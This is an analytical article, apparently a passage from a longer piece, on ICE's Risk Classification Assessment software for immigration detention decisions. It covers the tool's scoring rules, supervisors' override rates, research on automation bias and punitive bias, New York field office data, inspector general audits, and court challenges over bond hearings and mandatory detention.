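| Low | Medium | Supervisor to determine | Release | Supervisor to determine |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | No bond |
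| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
| High | High | Bond | No bond | No bond |

In the first version, only one of the nine combinations led to release, but none led to detention without bond. By 2015, five led to detention without bond. The first version also proposed a bond amount by adding the public safety and flight scores and multiplying the total by $1,000. Someone with 7 public safety points and 2 flight points would get a recommended bond of $9,000.

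The officer can then add a comment for the supervisor. The supervisor must give written reasons for overriding a recommendation, but not for making a decision when the tool returns "supervisor to determine".

### One case under three sets of rules

In an invented case, police arrest a man for drink-driving, and he comes to ICE's attention before any court has convicted him. He entered the country without authorisation in 2008 and has no other criminal record, no earlier departures or removal order, and no removal charge that requires detention. He has valid identification and has lived at the same address for several years with his non-citizen wife and their US-citizen daughter. The officer finds no special vulnerability.

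His public safety score is 7, all of it from the drink-driving charge, so he is a medium risk under all three sets of rules.

His flight score depends partly on whether the officer treats the arrest as a sign of drug use. ICE's 2013 training materials included alcohol under drug use and told officers to look at drink-driving charges. An officer who follows this guidance adds a point for a history of drug use, so the same arrest counts in both scores. The 2015 column has a wider range because it is unclear from the released tables whether identification and drug history still counted.

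| Fact | First version | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with immediate family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at the same address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| US citizen child | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Valid identification | −1 | −1 | −1 or 0 |
| Alcohol counted as drug history | 0 or +1 | 0 or +1 | 0 or +1 |
| Entry without authorisation before 2014 | Not scored | Not scored | 0 |
| Total flight score | −5 or −4 | −10 or −9 | −4 to −2 |
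| Flight risk | Low or medium | Low | Low |
| Output | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |

The man's 2015 result follows the combination table that Evans and Koulish reconstructed. However, they write in the text that the 2015 rules recommended detention without bond for everyone with a medium or high public safety rating. If the text is right and the table is wrong, his 2015 result would instead be detention without bond.

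According to the tables, the RCA makes no recommendation about this detainee. The supervisor receives two ratings, is free to choose the outcome, and can detain him without recording a reason. Human review cannot serve as a safeguard against a wrong recommendation here because there is no recommendation to review. The word "medium" may still influence the supervisor's decision.

The 2015 result would be different if the man had arrived in February 2014, because the 2015 rules gave 14 flight points for entry without authorisation after 1 January 2014. With the same home and family when ICE assessed him in 2015, he would score between 10 and 12, a high flight risk, and the RCA would recommend detention without bond. More community ties would not change this recommendation. Evans and Koulish count at most six negative points for ties under the 2015 rules, which would leave him at 8, a medium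 risk. Combined with his drink-driving charge, that score still means detention without bond.

### What the supervisor could not see or check

The supervisor's screen showed the person's name, age, citizenship and case status, the two risk levels, the vulnerability and mandatory detention results, and the recommendation. Icons marked a criminal history or a final removal order. Supervisors could open the individual factors behind a rating, but ICE did not require them to. A supervisor who did so could find that a conviction belonged to someone else or that the officer had left out a child, but could not tell from the factors whether 7 was the right number of points for a drink-driving charge.

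A medium public safety rating covered very different people. In the first version, three traffic offences could produce one, and so could the invented man's arrest. A single charge of intentional homicide also scored 7, which meant a medium rating if nothing else was on the record. A supervisor who saw only the rating could not tell these cases apart.

The label's meaning also changed over time. In the first version, a recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana scored 2 points, which counted as low risk. The 2014 rules raised the score to 4 and lowered the threshold for medium risk to 4, so a person with the same record became a medium risk. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that ICE made the change because people with such convictions had committed crimes after release.

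ICE scored drink-driving in two different ways, which is a reason to doubt the 7 points. When the RCA recommended detention, it also recommended a security level for custody. For that calculation, the software replaced the special score with the offence's ordinary severity score of 2 points. ICE therefore treated the same charge as much more serious when deciding whether to detain someone than when deciding how closely to guard them. With 2 points instead of 7, the man in the example would have been a low public safety risk, and the 2014 rules would have recommended his release.

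The flight rating became even harder to interpret in 2015, when ICE rewrote it around the Obama administration's enforcement priorities, a list of the groups officers should try hardest to remove. The cut-off of 1 January 2014 came from that list. The new rules no longer counted earlier absconding or signs of commitment to the legal process, such as having a lawyer or a pending application. A supervisor who saw "high flight risk" might reasonably have thought the person was likely to disappear, when the rating mostly reflected the date of arrival.

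ICE produced no data to show that scoring recent arrival improved the prediction of flight risk or that it deserved 14 points. A person who has just arrived may have fewer reasons to stay in one place, but the rules already scored family and housing separately. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, report a similar problem with expedited removal. Most people with a high flight rating got it automatically because they were in that procedure, even if they were asylum seekers with family in the country and strong reasons to pursue their cases.

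Other relevant facts had no effect on the score, including eligibility for relief (a legal ground on which the person might be allowed to stay), eligibility for the visas reserved for victims of crime and trafficking, the length of any lawful status, arrival as a child and conditions in the home country. Eligibility for relief is relevant because someone with a good chance of winning their case has a reason to come to court. In the first two versions, a pending application took 2 points off the flight score, but a person who qualified and had not yet applied got no reduction. ICE instructed supervisors to consider such facts and listed them in a pop-up window that supervisors had to click to open.

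Even a supervisor who knew every rule would have lacked the most important information, how often the ratings were right. Flight risk is supposed to be a likelihood, but ICE attached no percentage to "medium". To find one, it would have had to follow people with that rating after release and count how many missed a hearing or failed to leave when ordered. A validation study does this for each level and checks whether people rated high abscond more often than people rated low. The designers said that the RCA followed "current industry standard risk assessment techniques", but the released documents do not explain that standard or show that ICE ever adjusted the points based on outcomes.

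The lack of a validation study in the documents DHS released does not quite prove that none exists. As part of the settlement, DHS certified that it had handed over everything it had on certain subjects, so any record missing on those subjects could be taken not to exist. Evans and Koulish list the subjects as guidance on overrides, the entry of crimes that trigger mandatory detention, and communication with detention centres about vulnerable people. Validation is not one of them. A proper study of flight risk is still very unlikely to exist, because the inspector general found that ICE headquarters was not tracking who absconded.

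A supervisor could therefore confirm every fact behind the hypothetical man's "medium" rating and still not know whether he was more likely to miss a hearing or hurt someone than a person the RCA rated low.

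## What ICE officers did with the recommendations

Supervisors could not tell how accurate the RCA's ratings were, but at first they often disagreed with them. HSToday's account of the inspector general's 2015 audit covers 228,095 decisions between 30 July 2012 and 31 December 2013. The RCA made no recommendation in 41,971 of these cases (18.4 percent), and officers overrode its recommendation in 49,861 (21.9 percent).

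ICE officers overrode about 27 percent of the recommendations they received. These overrides and the cases without a recommendation together made up 40 percent of all cases, so officers followed a recommendation in only 60 percent.

After ICE changed the rules in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6 percent, according to Vice. ICE had rewritten the recommendations to resemble the decisions its officers were already making, which would have lowered the rate even if the tool had become no more accurate and officers trusted it no more than before.

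### How ICE edited the overrides away

*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) describes the RCA as a nudge, a default that leaves people free to choose but makes one choice slightly easier. An officer who disagreed with a recommendation had to write down why. The Obama administration hoped the tool would make detention decisions less harsh, but many of the people using it opposed the policy behind it. In 2012 a group of ICE agents, some from the branch that runs the RCA, sued the administration over the enforcement memos that had shaped the tool's rules.

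ICE headquarters treated the overrides as a sign that the tool was faulty. In January 2014 it told field offices that new rules would bring recommendations closer to ICE's priorities and to "actual Detain/Release decisions", so supervisors would need to override them less often. Koulish and Evans (2020) report in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that ICE used override rates to judge how well the tool worked.

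A hypothetical example shows how such an edit affects the figures. The RCA recommends release for 100 people who each have one drug conviction, and supervisors detain 60 of them. ICE then raises the points for drug possession, so that people with the same record get "supervisor to determine". Supervisors again detain 60 of the next 100. The override rate for this group falls from 60 percent to zero, although the office treats people exactly as before. If ICE had instead made the RCA recommend detention for all 100, the override rate would be 40 percent if supervisors still released 40 people, and close to zero if they followed the new recommendation.

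ICE changed the software to suit its officials, even though human review is supposed to let them correct its errors. ICE also discarded useful evidence, because repeated overrides on one type of case suggest that either the rule or the staff may be wrong.

Some of the edits favoured release. The 2014 rules recommended it for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk, whose cases the first version had left to the supervisor. In February 2015, ICE stopped giving points for most traffic offences. But Koulish and Calvo found that the number of people with a low public safety rating fell sharply between 2012 and 2016, while the number with a high rating stayed fairly steady. The published version of *The Human Factor* concludes that when officers overrode low-risk ratings much more than high-risk ones, ICE's later scoring became more punitive. This fairly describes what happened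 at ICE, but the agency made only two major revisions in these years, too few to establish a general rule.

### Measuring a leaning towards detention

Koulish and Calvo used records of 1.4 million assessments made between 2012 and 2016 under 19 versions of the RCA. They defined punitive bias as officers being more willing to override recommendations in low-risk cases than in high-risk ones, with risk measured by the public safety rating. Because the scoring rules stay the same within a version, they analysed two versions separately. Officers used version 2.3 around and after the 2012 election, and version 6.3 in the period before the 2016 election.

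| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, low-risk cases | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Override rate, high-risk cases | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap | 14.9 points | 18.6 points |
| Part of the gap due to measured differences between cases | 10.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Remainder, which the researchers call punitive bias | 4.7 points | 9.9 points |

(The working paper's text gives smaller gaps of 12 and 16 points, apparently because a caption swaps two of the rates.)

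Some of each gap could come from ordinary differences between the two groups. People with a low public safety rating might more often have a high flight rating, for example, or arrive when the office is busy. Koulish and Calvo separated out these influences with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists often use to study pay gaps. With a single background factor *x*, such as the number of cases in the office, the calculation starts from one equation for each group:

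Low-risk override rate: *D*ᴸ = *a*ᴸ + *b*ᴸ*x*ᴸ

High-risk override rate: *D*ᴴ = *a*ᴴ + *b*ᴴ*x*ᴴ

Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives:

*D*ᴸ − *D*ᴴ = *b*ᴴ(*x*ᴸ − *x*ᴴ) + [(*a*ᴸ − *a*ᴴ) + (*b*ᴸ − *b*ᴴ)*x*ᴸ]

Here *x*ᴸ and *x*ᴴ are the average values of the background factor in each group, and *a* and *b* describe how the override rate depends on it. The first term on the right is the gap that would appear if officers responded to that factor the same way in both groups and only the circumstances differed. The part in square brackets is the rest of the gap.

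The remainder roughly doubled between the two versions, although officers overrode recommendations less often overall. They almost stopped overriding recommendations in high-risk cases but still overrode them in one in five low-risk cases.

This method does not support calling the remainder "bias". The remainder includes everything missing from the model, such as a police report that gave an officer good reason to doubt a low rating. It would also be positive if the RCA underrated danger more often than it overrated it. A low public safety rating does not always lead to a recommendation of release. In the first version, the recommendation for someone with a low public safety risk and a high flight risk was detention with bond, so some overrides in the low-risk group may have helped the person.

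The timing of the overrides is better evidence that officers were responding to more than the case files. Under version 2.3, the override rate fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent in the year after the 2012 election, perhaps because officers were getting used to a new tool. Under version 6.3, it rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. The scoring rules had not changed and officers had been using the RCA for years, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the rise. But the mix of cases was also changing, with more people arriving who had a high flight rating and a low public safety rating.

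On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. In the six weeks around the endorsement, officers overrode 26 percent of the 5,060 assessments with a low public safety rating. They overrode 43.5 percent on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1 percent on the Wednesday. The endorsement had no bearing on whether a particular detainee would abscond or hurt someone. But the working paper's regression for the same weeks has a much lower baseline override rate, 7.4 percent, so the size of the jump is less certain than the daily figures suggest.

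Koulish and Calvo also suspected that one case could affect the next. An officer who has just read a violent sex offender's file may be more reluctant to accept a low rating for the next person, even though the cases are unrelated. The results for version 6.3 fit this idea, since the remainder was larger where officers were handling more people with a high public safety rating. Version 2.3 showed no clear effect. A heavier total caseload went with a smaller remainder under version 2.3 but a larger one under version 6.3, so the study offers little support for the idea that busy officers defer to the tool.

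### Detaining vulnerable people

Using DHS figures, Evans and Koulish report that ICE detained 63 percent of people who had a recorded special vulnerability and were not subject to mandatory detention.

The first version of the RCA hardly ever recommended detention for this group, so a supervisor who detained such a person under that version either rejected a recommendation to release or decided without a recommendation. Excessive trust in the software cannot explain those detentions. But the 63 percent is a single total and does not show how many of the detentions happened under the first version.

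The Center for American Progress (2016), a think tank, obtained figures on LGBT immigrants, whom DHS treats as potentially vulnerable in detention. ICE detained a larger share of those not subject to mandatory detention in fiscal year 2015 than in the year before, although the Secretary of Homeland Security had issued new enforcement priorities in between. The think tank concluded that officers had ignored the priorities. But partway through fiscal year 2015, ICE also rewrote the RCA to recommend detention without bond for more combinations of ratings. Officers may have been following the tool more closely while departing further from what the Secretary intended.

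### New York after the bond recommendation ended

The most detailed local figures come from ICE's New York City field office. The table combines the RCA's recommendations, as Koulish and Evans report them, with final decisions reported by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), which was suing ICE over the office's detentions. Koulish and Evans treat the people in these counts as legally eligible for release.

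| Year | RCA: release | RCA: bond | RCA: no bond | RCA: supervisor to determine | Decision: released | Decision: bond | Decision: no bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 61 | 1,341 | 2,576 | 1,181 | 960 | 1,112 | 3,087 |
| 2014 | 292 | 580 | 2,082 | 966 | 1,025 | 559 | 2,336 |
| 2015 | 80 | 26 | 1,439 | 381 | 116 | 45 | 1,765 |
| 2016 | 83 | 0 | 1,100 | 341 | 84 | 1 | 1,439 |
| 2017 | 148 | 0 | 2,365 | 456 | 71 | 4 | 2,894 |
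| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 2,848 | 440 | 45 | 1 | 3,242 |

In 2014, supervisors in ICE's New York office released 1,025 people, a quarter of those who came before them. The RCA had recommended release for only 292, so at least 733 people were released without that recommendation. The RCA may have left most of those cases to the supervisor.

In February 2015 ICE removed bond from the RCA's recommendations. Supervisors could still offer it, but they almost stopped doing so. The number of people the office detained with the option of bond fell from 559 in 2014 to 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. If supervisors had been relying on their own judgement, they should have kept offering bond in at least some cases, since many of the people they dealt with in 2016 must have resembled people they had offered bond in 2014.

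The NYCLU argues that the change in the tool's recommendations caused the change in decisions. The order of events is consistent with this, but supervisors' decisions changed more than the recommendations did. Between 2014 and 2015, the share of people whom the RCA recommended for detention without bond rose from 53 to 75 percent, while the share whom the office detained without bond rose from 60 to 92 percent. The new software also coincided with new enforcement priorities, which supervisors could have followed even without a recommendation.

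### The change of 5 June 2017

At the start of 2017, the RCA could recommend release for people rated low risk for both flight and public safety. On 5 June, ICE removed that option, so the RCA could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE also changed the rules so that the RCA referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. The RCA then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

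In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), David Hausman measured the effect with a regression discontinuity in time. Comparing release rates in 2016 and 2018 would not isolate the software, because the government had also changed whom it arrested. This method, which Sloan and colleagues also used in Texas, looks instead for a sudden jump on the date of the change. The researcher fits one trend line to the release rate before 5 June and another to the rate afterwards, and measures the distance between the two lines on that date. In a simple version:

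Release rate on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + *τA* + *dtA*

*t* counts the days from 5 June, and *A* is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on. The terms *b* and *d* let the release rate rise or fall at different speeds before and after the change, and *τ* is the jump in that rate at the change. The jump measures the effect of the new software only if the people on either side of the date were alike and nothing else affecting release changed that day.

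Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Afterwards, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, even though the RCA now recommended detention for almost everyone. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the recommendation.

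That last result counts against a second level of review. The officer who interviewed the person decides that the tool is wrong, and the supervisor restores the tool's recommendation. Hausman could not tell how many of these officers were right without knowing what the people would have done if released. But supervisors were cancelling more of the few corrections that could have offset the new rules.

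A fairly small number of extra overrides would have kept the release rate at 10 percent. In 1,000 hypothetical cases after the change, the RCA would recommend detention in 920 and refer 80 to a supervisor. If supervisors released half of the 80, they would need to override 60 of the 920 detention recommendations, or 6.5 percent, to reach 100 releases. Reviewers who judged similar people as they had before would have done roughly this.

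In one of the studies Hausman uses for comparison, bail judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and over half of recommendations to detain, almost the reverse of the pattern at ICE. He knows of no setting in which judges virtually never overrode recommendations to detain, and suggests that ICE officers may follow nearly all such recommendations because they lack judges' independence.

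Hausman's estimate covers everything that ICE changed on 5 June. The agency altered the flight risk scores along with the recommendations, and he could not separate the two effects. If managers also explained the purpose of the new rules to staff that day, the estimate includes the effect of that message too. The data did not include nationality or race, so he could not check whether the change affected some groups more than others. A jump on one date also does not show how long an effect will last. The effect of the Texas bail scores disappeared within two months, but New York's annual figures show that releases there were still rare in 2018.

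### Overrides that rose before the software changed

Officers in New York began to turn against release several months before the software's recommendations shifted that way, so the software change did not start the trend, though Hausman's result could give that impression. President Trump issued an executive order on immigration enforcement in January 2017, and about three weeks later his Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's criminal history or level of risk. Koulish and Evans found that the override rate for people with a low public safety rating rose from about 15 percent in February to almost 40 percent in May.

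The override rate then dropped quickly in June because the RCA no longer recommended release, which was the recommendation officers had been rejecting. In 2017, the RCA recommended release for 148 people in New York, but the office released only 71, so officers must have overridden at least 77 of the recommendations.

Koulish and Evans conclude that the overrides led ICE to change the software, as overrides had in 2014. That is plausible, but the new administration's orders could have caused both the overrides and the change.

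The New York evidence is compatible with Hausman's because his method measures only the additional fall on 5 June. By then, officers were already rejecting many recommendations to release, which left fewer releases for the software to prevent. If ICE had changed the RCA in January, before the new orders, the fall might have been larger. A steep trend just before the change also makes a sudden fall harder to measure, because the result depends more on how the researcher fits the trend line.

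Press reports described a fall from 47 percent to 3 percent in New York but differed on what the percentages measured. The Washington Post's *A lawsuit against ICE reveals the danger of government-by-algorithm* presented them as the share of arrested people whom the algorithm recommended for release. Slate's *How Automation Bias Encourages the Use of Flawed Algorithms* linked the 3 percent to actual detention, reporting that nearly everyone stayed in custody until their first hearing.

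The Washington Post's reading cannot be right, because the RCA did not recommend release for more than 7.5 percent of New York's cases in any year from 2013 to 2018. The figures do fit officers' decisions about people rated low risk for both flight and public safety. Based on Koulish and Evans's yearly counts, about 52 percent of this group avoided detention without bond between 2013 and 2016, and about 4 percent did in 2018 and the first part of 2019.

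By 2018 the ratings hardly affected whether the office detained someone. In 2014 it detained without bond 35 percent of people with two low ratings and 84 percent of those with two high ratings. In 2018 it did so for 96 and 99 percent. The change began before the Trump administration. In 2016, when the RCA still recommended release for people with two low ratings, the office was already detaining 61 percent of them.

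The people arriving in custody had also changed in a way that should have led to more releases. According to Koulish and Evans, people with a low public safety rating made up 14 percent of those the office detained without bond in 2016 and 29 percent in 2017. The Intercept (2020) reported that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit over New York's practices argued that an office that actually assessed each person would have released a larger percentage after 2017, because more of those arrested qualified.

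When the removal of the release option became public, an ICE spokesman told Vice that the RCA could still make recommendations on bond eligibility and that deportation officers always made the final decision. In New York, the RCA did not recommend bond for anyone in 2016, 2017 or 2018. Officers there made the final decisions, and in 2018 they released 45 of 3,288 people.

### Which explanations fit

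ICE officers rejected most recommendations to release. Automation bias alone cannot explain this, because it would produce few overrides in either direction. A fixed determination to detain is not a full explanation either, because releases fell by half when one of the RCA's recommendations was removed. That would not have happened if officers had been ignoring the RCA.

Both findings make sense if most officers leaned towards detention and found it hard to go against the tool. An officer who wanted to detain someone the RCA recommended releasing only had to write down a reason, while an officer who wanted to release someone it recommended detaining also needed a supervisor to agree and risked blame if the person disappeared. Officers would then often override recommendations to release and hardly ever override recommendations to detain. Once the advice changed, some people they had been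 willing to release would stay in custody, because officers now had to justify releasing them.

The paperwork itself could affect officers' decisions. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on the New York City police, who stopped fewer people once they had to document each stop more fully. Their searches also turned up contraband more often, so the requirement seems to have discouraged weaker stops. After June 2017, ICE officers faced the same kind of requirement for nearly every release, but not for detentions that followed the recommendation.

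The events of June 2017 are harder to explain by justified trust. If the people on either side of the date were alike, ICE would have released about five in every hundred of them under the old rules but detained them under the new ones, even though their likelihood of absconding was the same. Unless the right decision depends on government policy rather than on the person, ICE decided wrongly about this group either before the change or after it, and its reviewers mostly accepted the recommendations both times.

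Cases without a recommendation also help test whether supervisors detain people out of deference to the RCA. In 2018 the RCA made no recommendation in 440 New York cases and left the decision to the supervisor. The office released 45 people in total that year and offered bond to one, so it must have detained at least 394 of the 440 (90 percent) without bond. Supervisors could not have been deferring to a recommendation in those cases, though the risk ratings on the screen may still have influenced them. They had either come to prefer detention in almost every case or believed that their superiors expected it.

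It is difficult to tell from these records whether officers were acting on their own views or obeying orders. The rise in New York's overrides from February to May 2017 followed new orders from the top of the department, which suggests obedience. The rise after the union's endorsement in September 2016 is more likely to reflect officers' own views, because Obama was still president and the endorsement was not an instruction from management. Both motives could have been present in the same office. Koulish and Calvo's analysis cannot separate them, because it compares offices and dates rather than individual officers.

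These studies also cannot be used to calculate a catch rate, because they do not show which recommendations were wrong. The closest independent opinion comes from immigration judges, who decide without seeing the RCA's output. According to the New York lawsuit, as quoted by The Intercept, judges grant release on bond to about 40 percent of the people ICE has detained. A judge may hear new evidence and can require money as security, so a release does not prove that ICE made a mistake. Still, 40 percent is high for a group in which ICE had refused almost everyone release on any terms.

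## Later checks on the detention decision

After an ICE supervisor approves a detention, an auditor may examine the paperwork, an immigration judge may order release, or a federal court may find the detention unlawful. Judges and courts have freed many people, but none of these checks has shown how often the RCA's recommendations are wrong.

### The inspector general's 2024 audit

The DHS inspector general examined the RCA again in June 2024, nine years after the first audit. HSToday reports that ICE did not complete an assessment for 129,250 of the 302,758 people (43 percent) it detained in fiscal year 2022, or for 79,977 of the 244,376 (33 percent) it detained in fiscal year 2023.

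The share of detainees assessed varied widely between field offices. In fiscal year 2023, Newark and New York assessed everyone, while Houston assessed 31 percent, Seattle 29 percent and Denver 25 percent. Officers in San Antonio understood that everyone in custody had to be assessed, but officers in Houston said each office could "do things their way". Assessing everyone does not prove that officers reviewed cases carefully, since the New York office had released hardly anyone in 2018.

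Over the two years, the RCA recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them (about 3 percent). The auditors reviewed a sample of 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 (71 percent).

The sample came entirely from releases, so it excludes the other 327,724 people, whom ICE presumably detained as the RCA recommended. HSToday reports no similar test of those detentions. If 4 percent of them were mistakes, ICE detained about 13,100 people needlessly, more than it released against the RCA's advice. The files might not have helped auditors much in such a test, because ICE required written reasons for overriding a recommendation but not for following one.

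A poorly justified release was not necessarily wrong. The RCA had rated 11,608 of the released people a high flight risk and only 328 a high risk to public safety. Nearly all the disputed releases therefore depended on the flight rating, and there is no known validation study of that rating. Under the auditors' test, an officer who rightly rejected a bad rating but wrote a short note failed.

The ICE office that oversaw the assessments disbanded in January 2017, and ICE did not reassign its work. Five months later ICE stopped the RCA from recommending release. The inspector general recommended that ICE put an office in charge again and adopt a formal policy on when to use the RCA and how to document decisions. ICE agreed to both and expected to finish by 29 November 2024. The policy recommendation is now closed, which suggests that ICE has written the policy, but the recommendation to put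 an office in charge is still open.

A stricter policy could make officers less willing to correct the RCA. The inspector general wanted clearer reasons, especially for decisions that depart from the RCA's recommendation. If the RCA still recommends detention in nearly every case, officers who want to release someone will have to do most of the extra writing.

### Bond hearings

When detention is discretionary, the detained person can ask an immigration judge for a bond hearing. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so they do not answer to the agency that wrote the RCA's rules.

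The judge makes a fresh decision about danger and flight risk without seeing the RCA's output, so the judge cannot anchor on a "high" rating. But the false information behind a rating can still reach the judge. If ICE's records wrongly list another man's robbery conviction under a detainee's name, the government's lawyer may bring it up at the hearing. The detainee can at least deny the conviction there, but he cannot dispute the points he got for arriving recently, because ICE doesn't show him the assessment.

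A judge's order to release someone also does not change the RCA. ICE declined to test the tool against judges' decisions, so a bad rule can keep causing needless detentions while judges reverse some of them one at a time.

Many people never reach a judge. They have to know that a hearing is possible, ask for it, and gather evidence such as a lease or letters from relatives while in custody, often without a lawyer.

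A simple product shows how much depends on access:

Share of needless detentions corrected = *h* × *a* × *g*

Here *h* is the share of needlessly detained people whom the law allows a hearing, *a* is the share of those people who ask for a hearing and get one, and *g* is the share of those heard whom the judge releases. If *h* is 70 percent, *a* is 50 percent and *g* is 60 percent, hearings correct only 21 of every 100 needless detentions, even though judges decide most of these cases correctly. If judges decided all of them correctly, hearings would still correct only 35.

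The burden of proof affects *g*. In *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*, the law professor Steve Vladeck describes hearings at which detained people must show that they are neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Some federal courts put the burden on the government instead. Mukendi Mbiya, an Angolan detained in New Hampshire, argued in *Mbiya v. Doe* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2026) that the immigration judges at both of his bond hearings had failed to make the government prove he was dangerous. The finding against him rested on a fatal pedestrian accident that the district court called unavoidable.

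### Velesaca v. Decker

A bond hearing decides one case, so it is poorly suited to exposing an office that refuses release to almost everyone. In early 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, tried to expose such an office through a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*. José Velesaca was in ICE custody, and Thomas Decker was the director of ICE's New York field office. The two organisations argued that the law on discretionary detention requires ICE to assess each person's danger and flight risk, and that the New York office had replaced these assessments with a policy of detaining nearly everybody. On this view, the supervisor's review still formally took place but could no longer change the result.

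Judge Alvin Hellerstein, of the federal court in Manhattan, found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. In spring 2020 he issued a preliminary injunction against the no-release policy and required individual decisions. The plaintiffs had release figures for the whole office, which a single detainee at a bond hearing would not normally have. Those figures showed the pattern even though nobody could prove that any particular low-risk person should have been released.

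The remedy was harder to enforce than to order, because a court can count releases but cannot easily tell how long an officer considered a person's case before choosing detention.

Lawyers would also struggle to win the same order today. Vladeck explains that the 1996 immigration laws bar class-wide injunctions in challenges to immigration detention. The Supreme Court read that bar broadly in 2022, two years after Hellerstein's order, so people who object to the same policy now mostly have to sue individually.

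### The wider reading of mandatory detention

On 24 December 2025, ICE officers looking for someone else in Queens spoke to Kulwinder Singh, an Indian national. He told them that he had entered illegally, and they arrested him. Border Patrol had released him in March 2024, the day after it first encountered him near the Californian border. In court, the government conceded that nobody had decided whether he was a flight risk or a danger, and that nothing in his circumstances had changed since his release. In *Singh v. Maldonado* (2026), Judge Orelia Merchant ordered ICE to free him on 29 January, after 36 days in custody.

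ICE had skipped the individual decision because the government now read the law as not requiring one. Two sections of the immigration statute are in dispute. Section 1226(a) allows ICE to detain or release people while their removal cases are pending. Under section 1225(b), officials "shall" detain certain applicants for admission, who have no right to a bond hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the agencies had long applied section 1226(a) to people who entered without inspection and section 1225(b) to people arriving at the border. On 8 July 2025, ICE reportedly issued guidance that applied section 1225(b) to both groups. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose precedents bind immigration judges, adopted the same reading in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado* in September 2025.

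Under Section 1225, anyone present in the country without having been admitted is an "applicant for admission". The government argues that such a person is therefore still seeking admission, however long ago they crossed the border. It also argues that when Congress changed the law in 1996, it did not mean people who evaded inspection to fare better than people who presented themselves at a port of entry. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed in *Buenrostro-Mendez v. Bondi* (2026) after reviewing the statute's text and history.

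Merchant rejected this reading in Singh's case. Section 1225(b) requires detention of an applicant who is "seeking admission", and those words would add nothing if every applicant were automatically seeking it. The government's reading would also make other parts of the law pointless. In 2025 Congress required detention for some people who had entered illegally and had been arrested for or charged with certain crimes. That would have been unnecessary if illegal entry alone already required detention.

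Most appeals courts have taken her side. Judge Shwartz, writing for the Third Circuit in 2026, held that detaining two men without hearings violated the statute and due process. The men had entered in 2001 and 2014. The Second Circuit ruled against the government on 28 April in the Barbosa da Cunha case, which the U.S. Supreme Court has since agreed to hear. The Sixth Circuit followed on 11 May, by two votes to one, according to The Rio Times' *US Judge Orders Cuban Migrant Freed* (2026). A federal judge in California had gone further in February, setting aside the Board's precedent in the *Order Granting Motion to Enforce and Vacating Yajure Hurtado* (2026).

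Where the government's reading applies, ICE can release people only on parole, a temporary release that officials may grant case by case for urgent humanitarian reasons or significant public benefit. Those grounds are narrower than a finding that someone is neither dangerous nor a flight risk, so a low risk rating from the RCA would not be enough for release.

The immigration judge cannot release people who are subject to mandatory detention under the policy. In the formula for bond hearings, *h* falls to zero for this group, regardless of how many people ask for a hearing or how carefully the judge would have listened. The policy also changes what counts as an error. If the statute requires detention, a recommendation to detain someone is legally correct even if that person would have attended every hearing without being detained.

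### Habeas petitions

People without access to a bond hearing can still file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a federal judge to decide whether their detention is lawful. By November 2026, immigration detainees as a whole had filed more than 97,000 petitions since January 2025, according to a Justice Department memo cited by Vladeck. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the petitions frivolous. Vladeck, a critic of the policy, disputes this with Politico's count of more than 26,600 rulings since July 2025, of which at least 22,150, about 83 percent, went against the government. By August, 469 district judges had rejected the government's reading of the law and about 54 had accepted it.

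In most of the cases behind the 83 percent figure, the judge decided whether ICE could hold a person without a hearing, which does not depend on how dangerous the person was. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often judges caught the RCA's mistakes. Some of the people who won may have been flight risks who were still owed a hearing, and others who never found anyone to write a petition may have stayed in custody needlessly. The rulings do show that ICE has been denying hearings on a legal theory that most judges consider wrong, which a better score or a more attentive supervisor would not have corrected.

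Where ICE holds someone can decide the outcome, because detainees must file in the district where they are held. Vladeck points out that the government chooses the place. Mario Artiga's case shows how quickly ICE can move someone. ICE had released him on a $2,500 bond in 2018, and by his account he had never broken its terms and had no criminal record. Officers arrested him at his Long Island home on 15 September 2025 while investigating someone else. Within a week, ICE had moved him to New Jersey, Louisiana and then Georgia. He had petitioned the New York court two days after his arrest, and Merchant (2025), in *Artiga v. Genalo*, granted the petition on 5 October. Someone who found a lawyer only after reaching Louisiana would have had to file in the Fifth Circuit, where the appeals court has since accepted the government's reading.

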